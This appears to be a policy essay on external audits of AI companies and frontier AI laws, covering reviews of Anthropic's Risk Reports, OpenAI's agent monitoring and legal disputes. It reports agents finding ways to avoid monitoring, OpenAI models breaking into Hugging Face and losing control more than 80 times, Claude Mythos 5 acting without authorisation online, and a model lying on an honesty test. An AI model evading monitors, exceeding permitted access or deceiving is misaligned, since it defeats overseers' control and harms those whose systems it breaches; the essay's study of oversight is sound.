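For a deployment rule, the most important difference is between Levels 1 and 2. A Level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, so they can report on the model but not on the company's conduct. A Level 2 auditor can compare the written rule with records and interviews, so Level 2 is the lowest level at which an outsider could say with some confidence that a company had kept an if-then commitment.

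Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. An auditor might find that the main public chatbot is well protected, while staff use a riskier model with wider permissions that the audit didn't cover. Or the company might change a filter or add a tool a week after the audit. They therefore recommend that findings expire when the facts behind them change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

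Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected Level 2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

One weakness of the scheme is that people may mistake a level for a safety grade, even though an auditor could establish at Level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. By the paper's own account, some professions would not call a Level 1 engagement an audit at all. Deeper access also does not fix a bad test. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every promised test, even if those tests missed the danger.

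Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work better than almost anyone, but they stand to benefit from more audits.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research began reviewing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. Each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff until 11 August. They worked under escort on OpenAI's premises, using company devices that never left the building.

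METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including ways for agents to avoid monitoring. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards. It also told both organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Keeping the details secret is reasonable, since a full account could help an attacker or a misbehaving model. But the evaluators could have said whether any redactions were important without revealing their contents. The public knows that there were gaps and that OpenAI says it has closed them, but has little basis for judging how serious they were.

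This review is hard to place in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, because the researchers saw internal code and talked to staff, roughly as at Level 2, but had only three weeks. The levels would be more informative if auditors rated access, time and freedom to publish separately, because a company can allow plenty of one while restricting another.

METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had patched. None severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Because those claims were public, METR could report both the system's flaws and what they meant for the claims.

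Such access can also reveal models that the public has never seen. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. This gave METR information that public documents almost entirely omit, though it still depended on each company to identify its most capable model.

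### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to support it.

Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability on offer was "less than 50 percent", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. Employees also read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and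 one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 employees below 50 percent and one missing answer. METR (2026) called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

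The missing answer probably did not change the conclusion, but it shows what a reviewer with access can add, because readers of the Risk Report could not have discovered the error. It also matters that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed them hard, but it had only summaries of those conversations.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is reasonable in a review after release, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release a model. METR began its official review on 6 March and finished on 27 April, when customers were already using Opus 4.6.

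Two reviews of the August Risk Report relied on very different amounts of information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. The METR team that reviewed the section on automated research also received extensive non-public data. That team used evidence unavailable to readers of the public report in finding that the models had plausibly crossed the AI research threshold.

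| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February Risk Report, automated research | Internal supplement, survey questions, answers to follow-up questions | Anthropic could veto the review or redact sensitive material; METR could disclose that redactions existed |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some staff | OpenAI could redact; reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |
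| Jurkovic and colleagues, August Risk Report, misalignment | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact any part |
| METR, August Risk Report, automated research | The private report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it |

Anthropic could have vetoed two of the reviews, but it neither vetoed nor redacted them. A veto can still influence a review that the company doesn't block, because reviewers know that a harsh report might not be published. Readers also see only the reviews that companies allowed. If a company had vetoed one and forbidden any mention of it, the public would not know.

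Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets better terms for a full external review. The reviewer must get a nearly unredacted report, may publish anything except confidential information, and should comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. But Anthropic still has to commission a review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model over its AI research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and reviewers need its approval.

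The same policy provides for a review closer to an ordinary audit, in which an outside party is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review would cover whether reports came out on time and the right people approved them, but not whether those people made sound decisions. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

### Government testing

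AISI is a government body, so it does not depend on AI companies for its budget, but it still needs their cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as voluntary. The work included testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI also found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to attackers. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. An evaluator with less time or less varied expertise might have stopped when the vulnerabilities seemed useless.

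Government testers can also publish findings that reflect badly on their own precautions as well as on the model they tested. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access while the model's cyber safeguards were off. The incident showed that outside evaluators need controls of their own.

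### Who pays, who chooses and who has time

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it has disclosed that free use of companies' products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. A company can therefore influence an evaluator without paying it, because an evaluator that loses access can no longer do the work.

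Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm would work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools, as NPR pointed out. Neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed this relationship. A harsh report could harm another part of Accenture's business, though this does not show that its evaluators will be lenient.

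In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for a METR team and listed independence requirements, including that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer's success also should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. This is a sensible standard, but few organisations with the right skills could meet it.

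Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, added that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A strict ban on such connections would exclude many people who know how to find problems. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest disclosure, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts that make it harder for companies to look for a lenient auditor.

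Shopping for a favourable auditor can mislead the public even when every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a weak safeguard. A company that can get a preliminary view from all five before hiring one has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one that approves. The public would see only a single favourable report from a respectable firm.

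Evaluators also get little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before release, although a standard adopted by several evaluators says 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its work and ended up with four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks only a legal requirement will change this.

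### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when firms choose and pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. It required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and sent the results to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

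Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

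Plants under the new arrangement also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

An AI auditor who wants to be hired again faces the same temptation, but parts of the audit are harder to check. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions a second time and compare the result with a legal limit, while nobody can measure whether a safeguard "sufficiently minimizes" risk. Such checks would therefore work best for the factual parts of an AI audit. A second team could rerun a sample of tests, or check whether the company had set the pass mark before it saw the results.

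Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants that needed similar measurements, but there are only a few frontier developers. Evaluating them also takes different kinds of expertise, and an expert on viruses may know little about protecting model weights. A public body could still choose at random among the two or three qualified teams in each speciality. A central fund would be easier to copy, but it would remove only the evaluators' dependence on company fees. METR's position suggests that someone other than the company would also have to guarantee evaluators access.

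The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. The plants also had a regulator that could punish them, which probably explains why more honest reports led to cleaner air. An honest audit of an AI company may have less effect if nobody has to act on it.

### Insiders who report

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers violated its policies on sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

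The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. Both accounts could be partly right. A company has to stop staff from passing on secrets carelessly, even to a trusted evaluator, and an employee can break a disclosure rule while raising a legitimate concern. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make outside evaluation less effective, because employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. A company could reduce this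 problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on which subjects staff may discuss, and by letting staff speak to the evaluator without a manager present.

Other insiders speak out when they leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the same week as the dismissals. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argued that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that the problem lay in their culture as well as their rules. That judgment deserves attention because of Robinson's job, but it is not evidence that OpenAI broke a particular commitment, which an auditor could investigate.

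Companies also have internal channels for reporting violations. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to one of several people, including an executive who does not report to the officer who runs the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, staff must also have the option of sending it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

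These arrangements make it easier to correct a mistake early. They don't tell the public much, because Anthropic decides whether to announce a breach, even a confirmed one that poses a serious safety risk. Anthropic also shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, which may do more for outsiders. Any of those employees could notice that the public version left out something important, though they would need to feel safe enough to object. Legal protection for whistleblowers matters most when internal reporting fails.

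### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it calls for four layers of control: companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether it works, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it has no legal force.

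The auditor's task is to assess whether a company's controls are operating "as intended", which is narrower than checking whether the company kept its if-then commitments. If a company intended to monitor only half of its AI agents and did so reliably, the auditor could truthfully report that the control was working as intended. The auditor would need a wider brief to ask whether half was enough, or whether the company had released a model without the safeguards its framework required.

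According to the National Law Review, the Accord does not set qualifications for auditors, define independence, specify test methods, or require companies to publish results. It also does not set out what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of vastly different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the Accord's wording supports this warning.

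On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

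The deadlines let outsiders check part of the Accord, since a company can name its auditor and show when it signed the contract. But the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for what those auditors will examine. Anthropic already works with several outside evaluators, so it might meet the December deadline without changing much.

The government may later take a larger role. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. That would let someone outside the company check the auditor. Under the current Accord, a company could hire a lenient auditor, send the report only to its board, and still meet the commitment.

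## What the law adds

The White House Accord has no legal force, and a company that broke its own framework used to risk little more than its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable models.

### From a promise to a duty

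SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's central provision, *California § 22757.12* (California Legislature, 2025), requires these larger companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a company that ignores its framework can break the law even if nobody gets hurt. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

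The law also makes clear which version of a framework applies. A company must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can still loosen its rules, but must do so publicly. It may also cut passages from the published text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to describe and justify these cuts as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the cuts were justified.

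SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company has followed its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that breaks a voluntary rule risks little by denying it, but under SB 53 a false denial may be a second violation.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says whistleblowers can sue for themselves if the company retaliates. This protection covers employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it applies when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so an employee in a dispute like the one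 over OpenAI's dismissals could not count on this protection.

### The laws compared

A State Assembly analysis describes California's SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies much less time to report a serious incident than California does, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

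The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
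| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Documents | Public framework, and a public report with each new frontier model | Public framework | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
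| Outside checks | None required | None required | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of sales, while a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue is $600 million, or about 11 days. California's $1 million fine alone would not persuade such a company to delay an important model. A court finding that the company had lied about safety might have more influence, because customers and investors would hear about it.

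Each law's coverage also depends partly on computing power, so it could miss a dangerous model that a company had trained more efficiently. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature recognized part of this problem, stating that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, impose fines, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

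Several of OpenAI's incidents happened just before these powers began, but the duty to report serious incidents already applied. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the June breach of the Australian health portal.

This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the duty to report depends on the definition of a serious incident, which covers outcomes such as death, serious property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI agent that breaks into a database without doing lasting damage may fall outside that definition. But the break-in would still show that the company's controls failed, and a regulator would want to know that before another agent does real damage. The institute therefore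 favours a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required, and the dispute was about the layout of a table. If the claim was right, OpenAI had also broken the law.

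In the relevant row of OpenAI's table, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes how a High model could help attackers. It also says that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

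OpenAI argued that this condition also applied to the safeguards, and in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) it promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework. It had no evidence that the model had the necessary autonomy, but admitted that it lacked robust tests for this ability and had relied on substitutes.

The text supports the critics' reading better than OpenAI's, because a company that wants a requirement to apply only under a certain condition can put that condition in the requirement. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* read the table much as the critics did, though it added "probably". OpenAI's reading does make some sense of the table's purpose. The safeguards against misuse deal with the first risk, so those against misalignment presumably deal with the second, which mentions autonomy.

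If the critics were right about the wording, OpenAI had little room to argue that it had complied anyway. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the safeguards report its framework requires for such risks.

It is unclear whether the state ever examined the allegation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office later announced an investigation into OpenAI, but it concerned the break-in at Hugging Face.

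SB 53 made the dispute more serious because OpenAI had to defend its reading of the table as compliant with the law. But the law did not appoint anyone to settle what the table meant before the model was released. A company could ask a regulator for a ruling in advance, as taxpayers can in many countries, and publish the answer. That would take time, but much less than a lawsuit after the release.

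### The reward for vague drafting

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its thresholds but lets the company choose them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it, and not violate it. A company can therefore reduce its risk of breaking the law by making fewer or weaker commitments.

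Gallagher describes an example from xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay published by the Midas Project. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a named honesty test. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Anyone could see the problem because the framework specified a test and a number. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a company watching this would have had a good reason to leave numbers out of a framework that the law would soon make binding.

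Anthropic instead published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, this document is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed commitments therefore stayed voluntary, and its legally binding ones were vague. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy in one way, because it forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. But Anthropic could honestly announce that it was dropping a safeguard from the voluntary policy without breaking that rule.

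Illinois's audits won't solve this problem. An auditor can check whether a company did what its framework required, but if the framework requires little, the company will pass.

A good reply to this criticism is that legislators don't know where the thresholds should be. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who says SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The companies' own record supports this. Anthropic needed three definitions of its AI research threshold within five months of 2026, and one test after another has saturated. If a legislature had set a numerical threshold in 2024, that threshold might now be useless but still binding.

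Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write technical standards, but objects to leaving the job to the companies. In the United States, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal agency writes the accounting rules for public companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would set the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods of achieving them. These bodies could revise a threshold faster than a legislature, but companies could choose the most lenient body, as they can with auditors.

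A law can also require precision while letting companies choose their own pass marks. It could require each framework to specify a test, the result that triggers action, the safeguard that follows, and the person who decides. Outsiders could then compare the pass marks and see when one had not been met.

Signatories to the EU's Code must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must justify the tiers, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Every signatory must also assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI left persuasion out of its own framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. A signatory cannot leave manipulation out of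 its assessment for that reason.

The company must send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release, and must usually bring in independent evaluators. It can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office can then question whether the company's tiers and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company followed them. Signatories still choose where each tier begins, so the Code leaves them some room to write vague rules, though less than they would have without it.

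### What a regulator can find out

After the break-in at Hugging Face, some critics argued that OpenAI's models had already passed its Critical threshold. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed that, and whether it would put Critical safeguards in place before continuing. OpenAI did not have to answer him, but a state with subpoena power can require a response.

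California subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models and broke its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Readers of system cards could not have worked out that number. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these incidents are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

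The state also complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. If a company resists a subpoena, the state has to ask a court to compel an answer, which can take longer than the few months between model releases.

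The suit's two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The orders could matter far more than the penalties, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

A company's public promises can create legal risk even outside SB 53, because a state can argue that they misled people. This risk may discourage companies from exaggerating their precautions, but it may also lead them to publish less unless the law sets a minimum for what they must disclose.

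### Proposals for stronger rules

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the United States to go beyond transparency laws. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators can ground if they fail safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

In the essay of 30 November that announced Anthropic's own 14-day wait, Amodei outlined five rules for Congress to adopt:

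- Companies would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

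The last of these is an if-then commitment that the company could neither rewrite nor waive, and it would also cover training. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied. That liability would give companies a reason to deal with dangers the rules miss. But whoever writes the limits would still face the difficulty that Ball describes.

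Some critics want much stricter laws. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. By contrast, Gallagher reports that the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks in their place.

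Some legal powers and duties also depend on other steps being taken first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier OpenAI proposal for listing duties without stating the steps that some of them depended on. Amodei's plan could have the same problem. A power to block training is of little use until an agency has tests it can defend in court, and mandatory testing needs more qualified evaluators than the few dozen organisations that now exist. Illinois has partly allowed for this by delaying its audits until 2028.

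Critics also commonly object that strict rules protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that rules made for laboratories that can afford many lawyers let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic would have an advantage under Amodei's plan because it already does several things the plan would require, while its competitors would have to catch up.

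How serious this is depends on the rule. An audit costing $1 million would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company that had just reached $500 million, and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. That burden is 40 times heavier for the smaller company, but still light. Strong security for model weights costs far more and could keep a small competitor from reaching the frontier. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own does, might instead help smaller competitors, because it slows the leaders and gives the others time to catch up.

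Le Pogam also objects that the plan would give officials great power without ensuring that they are trustworthy. An official could block a model for political reasons, or approve one because they favour the company that made it. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the power to catastrophic risks, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal to a court. The published reasons would have to leave out some details that could help attackers, so the court would need to see the full evidence in private.
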